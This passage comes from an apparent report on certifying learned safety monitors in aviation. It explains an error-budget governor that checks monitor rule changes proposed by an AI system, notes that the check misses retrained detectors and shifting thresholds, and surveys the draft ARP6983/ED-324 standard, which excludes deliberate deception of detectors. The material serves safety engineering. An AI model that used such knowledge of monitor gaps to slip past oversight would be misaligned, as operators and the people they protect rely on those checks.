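The governor also limits errors over the monitor's lifetime. With a total error budget of 5 per cent, it can allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error for the first change, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on. The probability that it ever activates a rule whose average success probability in the test was too low is then at most 5 per cent, however poor the AI system's proposals are. But this bound concerns the alarms used in the test, and the evidence may no longer apply if conditions change after activation.

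The method checks changes to a formula but not changes to a detector. If engineers retrain the network behind "pad clear", the formula's meaning changes even though its text, including the protected parts, stays the same. The threshold that Jadhav and colleagues use moves after every successful run, which has a similar effect. A hospital or drone operator would therefore need a comparable test for new network weights and thresholds, with separate results for the most dangerous cases.

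### Where the standards stand

Aviation has no finished industry standard for certifying learned components. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on a draft that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to the committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from August to mid-September 2025. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

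The slides do not discuss monitors, but they define a "machine learning constituent" as a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them, which seems to include a learned monitor. If so, the planned scope of the first edition would exclude many monitors in the research literature. It covers only models trained by supervised learning, so a detector trained on labelled successes and failures would qualify, but an autoencoder trained on unlabelled normal images might not. It also excludes models that continue to learn in operation.

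The draft goes only up to development assurance level C, on a scale where level A applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. ASTM F3269-21 requires the monitor to be assured, but the new standard would offer no way to assure a learned monitor that needs level A or B, which likely includes a monitor that is the last protection against a fatal crash. The first edition also excludes information security, including deliberate attempts to deceive a detector. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security, also with a target date of 31 December 2026.

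The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine-learning applications in March 2024 as non-binding guidance for applicants. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard.
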